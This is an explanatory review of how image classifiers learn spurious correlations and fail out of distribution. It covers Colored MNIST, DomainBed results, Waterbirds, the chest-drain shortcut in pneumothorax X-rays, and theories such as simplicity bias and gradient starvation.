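# Spurious correlations and out-of-distribution failure in image classifiers: Colored MNIST, PACS and OfficeHome

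## What spurious correlations are and how the tests are set up

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures, and nearly all current ones learn from examples that people have labelled. A spurious correlation is a relation between a visible feature and the label that holds in those examples but not elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example, a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The classifier learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It makes few errors on its training pictures but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

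Arjovsky and colleagues call this a thought experiment, but it is based on a real observation. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels a commercial image tagger gave three photographs of cows. For cows in an Alpine pasture, it gave "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, it gave "mammal" but not "cow".

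Three photographs are too few to establish a pattern, so Beery and colleagues also ran an experiment with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of the animals in new pictures from those locations and 41% in pictures from other locations. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Scenery is probably only part of the problem, since lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from place to place.

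The lower error rate corresponds to in-distribution accuracy, or accuracy on new data from the training conditions. The higher one corresponds to out-of-distribution accuracy, or accuracy on data from different conditions.

### Features, loss and ordinary training

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) writes the network as two parts, f = w ∘ φ. The first part, φ, turns an image's pixels into a list of numbers called features. One feature might track how green the picture is, and another whether there is a hump. The second part, w, is the final layer. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A network can therefore misclassify the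 beach cow because φ never computes the animal's shape, or because φ computes it but w gives it too little weight.

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss, ℓ, which grades one prediction against one correct label. The loss is near zero when the network gives the right class a high probability and large when the network is confidently wrong. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the f that makes the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

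(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ is the first image, y₁ is its label, and so on. The formula doesn't include where an image came from or why a feature predicts the label, so a classifier trained to minimize the average will use greenness if doing so lowers it.

Data from more than one source show most clearly what the formula leaves out. A domain, or environment, is a set of data collected or generated under one condition, such as photographs from one country, scans from one hospital, or all the sketches in a collection. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, one where 80% of cow pictures show pasture and one where 90% do. They leave the other details open, so suppose that camels stand on sand in the same proportions and that both countries supply equally many pictures. The rule "green means cow, sand means camel" is then right 85% of the time on the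 pooled data, which looks decent. In a third country where only 10% of the animals stand on their usual ground, it would be right 10% of the time. The training data already showed that the rule's accuracy varied by country, from 80% to 90%, but pooling the pictures hides this difference.

Researchers often deliberately discard information about how their data differs by source. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test cleaner, but it removes the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

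### What makes a correlation spurious

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change in other data. A stable feature has the same relation to the label in every domain under consideration. In the example, the background is the shortcut feature and the animal's shape is the stable feature.

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, so a spurious correlation can be very strong. In their numerical example, X₁ varies at random, the target Y is X₁ plus noise with a variance of, say, 10, and X₂ is Y plus noise with a variance of 1. Predicting Y from X₁ alone leaves an error variance of 10, while predicting it from X₂ alone leaves slightly less than 1. A least-squares fit to both gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 and X₁ a weight of 0.09. If someone then sets X₂ to a million,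 Y does not change, and neither does a prediction from X₁ alone, but the prediction from the fit to both jumps to around 909,000.

Some writers use causation to distinguish spurious cues from robust ones. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of a car classifier, for which the body of the car is a robust, causal cue and a highway in the background is a spurious, non-causal one. This definition usually agrees with the one based on stability, but the two differ when a background has no causal link to the label yet accompanies it everywhere the classifier is used. Such a background would cause no errors, so stability seems the better test for predicting failures.

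Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They apply the idea to language and game-playing systems as well as images. In one experiment, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to solve this task: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. The network learned location, and it did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between location and class.

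Testing on more pictures of the original kind would not have exposed this, because all three rules classify them correctly. High in-distribution accuracy is therefore no evidence of which rule a network follows. The training pictures also don't determine which rule is correct. People expect shape to distinguish a star from a moon, but that expectation comes from outside the data.

### Testing on something different

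If ordinary test sets cannot reveal a shortcut, the test data have to come from a different source. In domain generalisation, a model learns from several domains and must do well on another from which it has no training data. Domain adaptation is easier because the learner also gets unlabelled data from the test domain. For example, a hospital has an adaptation problem if it provides a thousand of its own undiagnosed scans before installing a classifier, and a generalisation problem if it installs the classifier without providing any. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that a domain generalisation method has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one, and that methods differ in what they assume.

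In the standard experiment, called leave-one-domain-out testing, the experimenter trains a classifier on all the domains except one and measures its accuracy on the one left out, called the held-out domain. The experimenter repeats this with each domain held out in turn and reports the average accuracy. With four domains, that average comes from four rounds of training and covers only a small sample of the ways real data can differ from a training set.

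Measuring worst-group accuracy does not require separate domains. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, split the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut feature, and report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. Their Waterbirds dataset places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land, which makes four groups. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained with ERM got 97.3% of test images right on average and 60.0% in the worst group. On a task of recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the shortcut feature, the two figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. In both cases the network had fitted even the worst group almost perfectly in training, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. The measure's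 drawback is that somebody has to suspect the shortcut first and label the test images for it.

Test domains can differ from training domains in two ways, which *OoD-Bench* (2021) calls correlation shift and diversity shift. In a correlation shift, a feature that appears in both training and test data changes its relation to the label. For example, sand appears with camels in training but with a cow in the test data. In a diversity shift, the test data contain feature values that were absent from training, as when a classifier trained only on photographs is tested on a pencil sketch of a cow. A real picture can involve both. A photograph of a cow on a beach might contain sand, which appeared with camels in training, and surf, which may not have appeared in training at all. Most existing datasets, however, mainly involve one kind of shift, and most methods do not perform equally well on both.

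This research often uses three datasets. Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in two colours. In training, colour predicts the label better than shape does, but at test time it is misleading. PACS shows the same few kinds of object in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. OfficeHome likewise shows everyday household and office objects in four domains (art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs).

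### The chest tube and the collapsed lung

None of these benchmarks involves patients. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), discusses the cows and camels alongside a medical case from a 2019 study that it doesn't name. The primary source is Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The condition is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray.

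The team took an existing network for a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and a radiologist reviewed its mistakes. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The team measured this with the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated cases, which can be fatal.

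The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels are also less accurate for images without drains. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, had checked a sample of the same collection by eye and agreed with 90% of the pneumothorax labels overall, but with only 60% where there was no drain. The sample had fifty pneumothorax images, so the 60% figure is probably based on about ten. If that figure is right and the mislabeled images look negative, even a perfect detector would get an AUC of about 0.80 (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), which is hardly above 0.77. The 0.94 is arguably stronger evidence, because Oakden-Rayner found that in images with a drain the lung often no longer looked collapsed, so the network had little besides the tube to use.

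In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether a classifier relies on the drain to detect a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They trained it on a different collection, in which only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax, then used an image-generating model to remove the pneumothorax from X-rays while keeping the drain. The classifier was right on 93.3% of the ordinary test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, because it still reported a pneumothorax in the rest. Poor editing probably doesn't explain the drop, since a second classifier, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain, was right on 81.7% of the edited images.

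The pattern also appears in other data and in newer models. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained on X-rays from Stanford and found an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn from images and text together, and five did better on images with drains. The sixth had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so the exception probably means little. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained new final layers on the features of one of these six models and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. However, they had to rely on computer-generated drain labels for the patients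 without pneumothorax, and when they checked five of those images, three labelled as having no drain did have one, so it is hard to say how much the small gap means.

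## Colored MNIST: a task where colour predicts better than shape

In the chest X-ray studies, it was hard to say how much a classifier relied on the drain, partly because nobody knew how many of the labels were wrong. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because the experimenter decides how often each feature agrees with the label. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST's handwritten digits to test their own training method.

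### How to build it

The task has two classes, "low" and "high", and three domains. Each image gets its label and colour in three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label, low for the digits 0 to 4 and high for 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which counts in both training and testing.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is high and green if it is low. Then swap the colour with a probability that depends on the domain: 10% or 20% in the two usual training domains, and 90% in the test domain.

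The second step deliberately makes a quarter of the labels wrong. Without it, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a classifier that used colour would lose accuracy even on its training data. The third step bases the colour on the final label, not the digit, so colour carries information about the flips that shape does not. For example, a 7 with a flipped label is usually green in training, so a classifier that uses colour can predict its label correctly when a perfect reader of handwriting would not.

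Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included the task in DomainBed, a set of seven datasets and nine training methods built to compare methods under equal conditions. Their version uses all 70,000 MNIST images, and no image appears in more than one domain. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with two colour channels. They describe the colours with blue instead of green, which makes no difference. They also list the disagreement rates as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 but report results for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so the 0.3 is probably an error.

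### The arithmetic

Shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every domain, which is odds of 3 to 1. Colour agrees 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other. If the two are equally large, that makes 85% overall, or odds of about 5.7 to 1. The label flips and the colour swaps are independent of each other, so multiplying gives the share of images in each of four cases:

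| Case | Training domains | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only shape right | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Only colour right | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Both wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |

The choice between the two features matters only in the middle two rows, where they conflict. In training, colour is right in these conflicts about 1.9 times as often as shape (21.25% of examples against 11.25%). The most accurate rule is therefore to always follow colour, which is right 85% of the time, and adding shape doesn't improve this accuracy. Shape only changes how confident the classifier should be, which is about 94% when the two features agree and 65% when they conflict. Since the loss depends on confidence, a network trained with ERM can lower its loss somewhat by learning shape, but not by following shape over colour when they conflict.

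In the reversed domain, the same rule is right 10% of the time. A rule that ignores colour is right 75% of the time in every domain, so it scores ten points lower in training and 65 points higher in the reversed domain. The 75% ceiling applies only to rules that ignore colour. Someone who knew that the colours had reversed could read them backwards and be right 90% of the time. A score clearly above 75% in any domain is therefore a sign that a classifier is using colour.

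In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculate the label probabilities for a single picture, which in the original colours could be a green 7. The probability that its label is "high" is 25% in the first training domain, 43% in the second and 96% in the reversed domain. "Low" is the more likely label in both training domains, so a network that predicts it has learned the training data correctly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets where the label probabilities for the same picture change between domains. In the others, the domain changes what the pictures look like but probably not which label is correct for a given picture.

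Real networks come close to these figures but don't match them. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM scored 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the reversed one. No rule based on shape and colour can beat 85% on new images from the training domains, so the network had presumably memorised some of the flipped labels. In the reversed domain, a classifier that follows shape in a fraction q of the conflicts scores 10 + 65q per cent. A score of 17.1% gives a q of about 0.11, so the network followed colour in roughly nine conflicts out of ten.

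The same researchers trained a network on greyscale copies of the images, and it scored 73.0% in the reversed domain. If a classifier correctly sorts a fraction a of the digits into low and high, its accuracy against the noisy labels is 25 + 50a per cent, so this network was sorting about 96% of the digits correctly. Its score is therefore close to 75%, the best a network can do without colour.

### ERM's scores by held-out domain

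Arjovsky and colleagues tested only on the reversed domain, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each of the three domains in turn. The scores below are for ERM with training-domain validation, which means choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by accuracy on data set aside from the training domains.

| Held-out domain (how often colour disagrees with the label) | Colour agreement in the training data | ERM accuracy |
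|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 72.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 73.2% |
| 90% | 85% | 10.0% |

The 10.0% is the score a classifier gets by always following colour. The other two scores are high because the training data then includes the reversed domain. With the 20% domain held out, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other. The average is 50%, so colour carries no information about the label in the pooled data. With the 10% domain held out, the average is 45%. Predicting the opposite of what colour indicates would then be right 55% of the time, but those odds of 1.2 to 1 are much weaker than shape's 3 to 1. Shape is the best rule in both cases, and both scores are close to the greyscale network's 73.0%.

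Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call a feature such as colour a nuisance, and data in which it is independent of the label, as in the 50% case, "nuisance-randomized". Their training method produces such data deliberately, by reweighting the images or generating new ones. In DomainBed, such data arises by accident from the choice of which domain to leave out. The cancellation also requires that the network cannot tell the training domains apart. If the digits in one domain had thicker strokes, a network could learn that red means high in thin digits and low in thick ones, and the two correlations would no longer cancel.

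So only one of the three rounds tests whether a method can resist a shortcut, but results are usually summarised as the average of all three. For ERM this average is 52.0%, which is about 21 points below two of the scores and 42 points above the third. A classifier that guessed between the two classes would have a similar average, but it would score about 50% on every domain, while ERM is wrong nine times out of ten on the reversed domain. The average also rises by only a third of any improvement on that domain. A method that raised the reversed-domain score from 10% to 73%, and changed nothing else, would raise the average by 21 points.

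Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, report two methods with nearly the same average accuracy but very different scores across domains. Adaptive risk minimisation, which adjusts a model to the test domain, scored 81.9%, 74.5% and 10.2%, averaging 55.6%. Their own method, TCRI, scored 54.7%, 60.1% and 53.0%, averaging 55.9%. Adaptive risk minimisation clearly uses colour, since 81.9% is above the ceiling for shape, and it fails when colour reverses. TCRI does about equally badly in every domain. Salaudeen and Koyejo recommend looking at the worst domain, where TCRI is far ahead, but its 53.0% there is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

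### Adding more training domains

If ERM's success depends on how colour relates to the label in the pooled data, adding a domain should change how well ERM does. Salaudeen and Koyejo tested this with two four-domain versions of the task. They chose hyperparameters by accuracy on the held-out domain itself (oracle selection), so their figures aren't comparable with the 10.0% above. The fair comparison is with the 26.5% that ERM scored on the reversed domain of the original task in their own experiments, also with oracle selection.

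One version adds a domain where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time. With the reversed domain held out, the average agreement in training is 80%, so colour still predicts the label better than shape does. ERM scored 16.3%. The change in average agreement doesn't explain a score below 26.5%, so the drop may be due to chance in training or in the choice of hyperparameters.

In the other version, the extra domain was also reversed, with colour agreeing with the label only 20% of the time. This lowered colour's average agreement in training to 63%, making shape the better feature. ERM's score rose sharply to 52.6%, but a classifier that used only shape would have scored about 73%. ERM also fell short of this on the other three domains, scoring between 58.4% and 67.0%. The networks seem to have kept using colour more than its accuracy justified.

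In DomainBed, ERM scored 72.7% on the domain with 10% disagreement after training on the domains with 20% and 90%. The average agreement in the training data explains this score better than Salaudeen and Koyejo's suggestion that ERM does well on many benchmarks because the held-out domain is a mixture of the training domains. Their suggestion can't be the whole explanation here, because a domain with 10% disagreement is not a mixture of domains with 20% and 90%.

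### Changing where the colour comes from

In the original task, the label determines the colour. Ahuja and colleagues compared this with three other ways of producing a correlation, using disagreement rates of 10%, 20% and 90% throughout.

The covariate-shift version leaves all labels unchanged. The experimenter colours each digit at random, then discards most of the images in which colour and label disagree (or, in the reversed domain, agree). The result is like a photo collection that happens to contain few cows on beaches.

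In the confounded version, a digit is usually red if its label stayed the same and green if its label was flipped. Colour alone then carries almost no information about the label, but colour and shape together carry a lot, because a classifier can read the digit and reverse its answer whenever the digit is green. That rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the reversed domain, the same as the colour rule in the original version. Checking whether colour correlates with the label would not reveal this shortcut.

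The hybrid version colours 80% of the images by the original method and the rest by the confounded one. The table gives ERM's accuracy on the reversed domain, converted from the error rates in the paper.

| Version | Ceiling without colour | 1,000 training images | 60,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 100% | 52.7% | 91.9% |
| Original | 75% | 22.0% | 28.0% |
| Confounded | 75% | 34.8% | 32.4% |
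| Hybrid | 75% | 34.6% | 40.3% |

More training data nearly solves the covariate-shift version but helps little with the other three. In the covariate-shift version, shape is always right, so training on enough examples favours shape over colour. In the other three, the shortcut is more accurate than shape on the training data, and adding examples doesn't change that. Ahuja and colleagues also prove, for a family of simpler regression models, that ERM keeps using this kind of shortcut even with unlimited data. Greater accuracy can't explain the 52.7% in the first row, since shape would have been perfect there too, which suggests that networks pick up colour partly because it is easier to learn.

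ERM scored 28.0% on the original version in the experiments of Ahuja and colleagues, but 17.1% in those of Arjovsky and colleagues and 10.0% in DomainBed, on essentially the same task. DomainBed used a different network, but Ahuja and colleagues copied the network design of Arjovsky and colleagues, so the gap between 28.0% and 17.1% must have another cause, possibly the length of training. Ahuja and colleagues went through the training data 100 times, which probably led their network to memorise many of the flipped labels and rely less consistently on colour. A method that beats ERM by about ten points on this task may therefore achieve no more than a change of training schedule would.

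### Different datasets with the same name

Other papers use the name "Colored MNIST" for tasks that differ even more. Some keep all ten digits as separate classes and give each its own usual colour. Some colour the background and leave the digit white, and many leave out the label flips. Scores on these datasets cannot be compared. A score of 10% is chance level in a ten-class version, but in the two-class version it means that the classifier always follows colour. A score of 90% on the reversed domain would be close to the ceiling in the covariate-shift version, but in the original only a classifier that predicted the opposite of what colour indicated in training could reach it. Before comparing two scores, a reader needs to check the number of classes, the rate of label flips, the disagreement rates and which domain was the test.

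### One shortcut, known in advance

The original Colored MNIST task is useful because its domains differ only in how often each colour goes with each label. It belongs to a family of datasets that Puli and colleagues describe, in which only the relationship between the nuisance and the label changes. The share of high and low labels and the handwriting are the same in every domain, so when a classifier's accuracy collapses in the reversed domain, colour is the only possible cause. The same conclusion would not be safe for the camera-trap pictures, because more than the scenery changed from place to place.

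This simplicity also limits what the task can show. It has a single shortcut with two values, and one inked pixel reveals it. The shortcut is also known in advance, and converting the images to greyscale removes it completely, which is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out using such knowledge on this dataset. Photographs may contain several shortcuts, each only partly reliable, and someone training a classifier on them usually has no list of what those shortcuts are.

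The label flips are probably the least realistic part of Colored MNIST. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues argue that when people label pictures by looking at them, the picture more or less determines the label. A background could then hardly predict the label better than the object does. But when the label for an X-ray comes from a biopsy, they note, the image may not fully determine it, and something incidental could predict it better than the visible signs of disease. Colored MNIST resembles the biopsy case. The covariate-shift version, on which ERM reached 91.9%, is probably a better model of ordinary labelled photographs and drawings.

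## Why training favours the shortcut feature

A network can rely on a shortcut whether or not the shortcut is needed to fit the training labels well. In the original Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so any learner that fits those labels well will use colour. Networks trained with ERM also relied partly on the shortcut in the covariate-shift version and in Waterbirds, even though the stable feature is enough to determine every label in both.

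Learners sometimes rely on a shortcut even when it predicts the labels less well than the stable feature, which would be enough on its own. This is harder to explain than reliance on a shortcut that is the better predictor. Researchers proposed four explanations between 2020 and 2023, and more recent work has extended and tested them.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that training picks out whichever feature needs the simplest decision boundary. They measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that classifies most accurately using that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the two classes alternate in five bands needs four.

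Shuffling one feature's values among the test examples, while leaving the other features alone, shows whether a network used that feature. Accuracy falls to chance if the network depended on it and stays the same if the network ignored it. In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one simple feature and many five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the five-band features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. Networks could still learn the five-band features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple feature was removed.

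Shah and colleagues joined each handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car and each handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly from the digit and ignored the photograph, although a network given only the photographs was right 95.4% of the time.

These pairs contain no counterexamples, so training never penalised the networks for using the digit alone. Another experiment by the same researchers did include counterexamples, with a simple feature that was right 95% of the time and several seven-band features that were always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was 98% or more, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions.

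Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output). After a few training steps, the network's weights on a one-piece feature were roughly √d times as large as those on a three-band feature, where d is the number of inputs.

Applying this to photographs is harder, because nobody knows how many straight pieces a boundary for "grass" or "cow" would need. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious features are simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that this line of work used partly artificial datasets because it had no general definition of a feature. They define the term, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

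### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation may explain how simplicity bias leads a network to learn one feature over another. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

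Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The size of the change depends on the gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes with that weight. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently has a loss near zero and contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Once the network can classify most examples this way using a quickly learned feature, those examples do little to help it learn other features.

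A small logistic regression shows this. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let the stable feature always equal the label. The shortcut is three times the label in 90% of images (the common ones) and minus three times the label in the other 10% (the rare ones). The model multiplies the features by weights s and c, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the label from the score's sign. Write P₁ for the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on a common image, and P₂ for the same probability on a rare image. The gradient then pushes the weights upwards by these amounts:

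push on s = 0.9 × P₁ + 0.1 × P₂

push on c = 3 × (0.9 × P₁ − 0.1 × P₂)

Both weights start at zero, so both probabilities start at 0.5 and the pushes are 0.5 and 1.2. With a step size of 0.5, the weights after one step are 0.25 and 0.60. Repeating the calculation gives the table below, where a negative score means the model gets the rare images wrong.

| Step | Stable weight s | Shortcut weight c | Score on rare images, times the label | Push on s | s if there were no shortcut |
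|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −1.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 | −1.29 | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.56 | −0.76 | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 2.22 |

The common images supply 0.45 of the initial push on s but only 0.10 after one step, because the shortcut has already made the model fairly confident about them. The stable weight then grows much more slowly than it would without the shortcut. The model gets every rare image wrong until step 20, although a rule using only the stable feature would have classified them correctly from the first step. The shortcut's scale causes this delay. If its values were ±1, the weights after one step would be 0.25 and 0.20, and the model would classify every image correctly from then on.

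Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one under three main assumptions: there are two features and two classes, the features share some training examples, and the network is so wide that its output is close to a linear function of its weights.

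Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy, adds a penalty on the square of the network's outputs. This keeps the network from becoming very confident, so examples it already gets right still contribute to the gradient. On the celebrity hair-colour task, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The worst-group gain is large for a method that doesn't use gender labels, although this version had four settings to tune.

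Spectral decoupling also scored 68.4% on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, against 23.7% for ERM. This is weaker evidence for starvation, because colour is the better predictor in that task's training data and Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the settings on the reversed domain. They found that the network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned colour. It scored 9.4% on images that contained only colour, the same as the ERM network, but its predictions had lower confidence, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

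### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked whether training would still favour a shortcut if the task gave it no good reason to. They set five conditions for an easy task:

- The stable feature predicts the label perfectly.
- Its distribution is the same in every domain.
- Within each class, the shortcut is independent of it.
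- The shortcut takes only two values in training.
- The two features reach the classifier as separate inputs.

They found that even linear classifiers can fail on such tasks, for two reasons.

They call one reason statistical skew, and the logistic regression above is an example. If training continued forever, that model would approach the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On this data, the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight. But gradient descent puts weight on the shortcut in its first steps and takes a very long time to remove it.

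Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the stable feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving the ratio therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The ratio's upper bound also grows with ln(p/(1−p)), where p is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. This factor is 0 when p is 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

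Their other reason, geometric skew, affects the max-margin classifier itself, so longer training does not remove it. It depends on some images being harder than others. Suppose the stable feature has a strength of only 0.2 in the hardest image in the common group, perhaps because the animal is half hidden. The rare group is less likely to include such a hard image because it is smaller, so suppose the feature has a strength of 1 in its hardest image. A classifier that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 5 to give the hardest common image a score of 1.

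A shortcut with values of ±1 lets the classifier reach the same margin with much smaller weights. With a stable weight of 1.67 and a shortcut weight of 0.67, the hardest common image scores 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1, and the hardest rare image scores 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. The overall size of the weights, √(1.67² + 0.67²), is about 1.8 instead of 5, so the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut. If the background of the hardest common image changes, its score becomes 0.33 − 0.67, which is negative, so the classifier mislabels it.

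The theorem in Nagarajan and colleagues generalises this. Let r be the size of the weights needed to classify the rare group from stable features alone, divided by the size needed to classify everything that way. If the shortcut's values are ±1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example, r is 1/5, which puts w between 0.11 and 4. These bounds are loose, but they become informative when r is near 0 or 1. As the rare group disappears, r falls towards 0 and the lower bound rises to 1. When the rare group is as hard to classify as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the shortcut's weight must be zero. Nagarajan and colleagues observed, but did not prove, that larger groups need larger weights. They saw this on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and suspect that larger samples contain harder pictures.

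One experiment tested statistical skew separately, using two copies of a set of images. The shortcut agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. The agreeing copy was then duplicated until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates add no new pictures, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced data still relied more on the shortcut, for both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

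### Availability against predictivity

In the logistic regression, the shortcut was a worse predictor than the stable feature but had three times its scale. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built a theory on the distinction between a feature's predictivity and its availability. Predictivity is how often the feature gives the right label by itself, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They varied availability by making the feature larger or by hiding it behind more layers of nonlinear processing. They criticise Pezeshki and colleagues' notion of feature strength for mixing the two properties.

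In one study, the stable feature was right 90% of the time, so some use of a correlated shortcut could be sensible. The researchers therefore compared each network with the best possible classifier and counted as bias only the network's extra reliance on the shortcut. Networks relied too much on the more available feature, sometimes even when it was the worse predictor. Adding layers increased the bias, while networks without nonlinear units had much less of it.

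Hermann and colleagues also proved that a linear network has no such bias, while a network with one layer of ReLU units does. ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, in units of the spread within the class. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to the worse predictor once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the better one. The theorem gives only the direction of the bias, not its size. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the effect near that threshold could be tiny.

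Their experiments with images are more convincing than the theorem. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. They then retrained it on versions of Waterbirds with larger birds, with patches of background removed, or with no background colour. Each change improved its accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. None of them changed how well the background type predicted the label, so predictivity can't explain the improvement.

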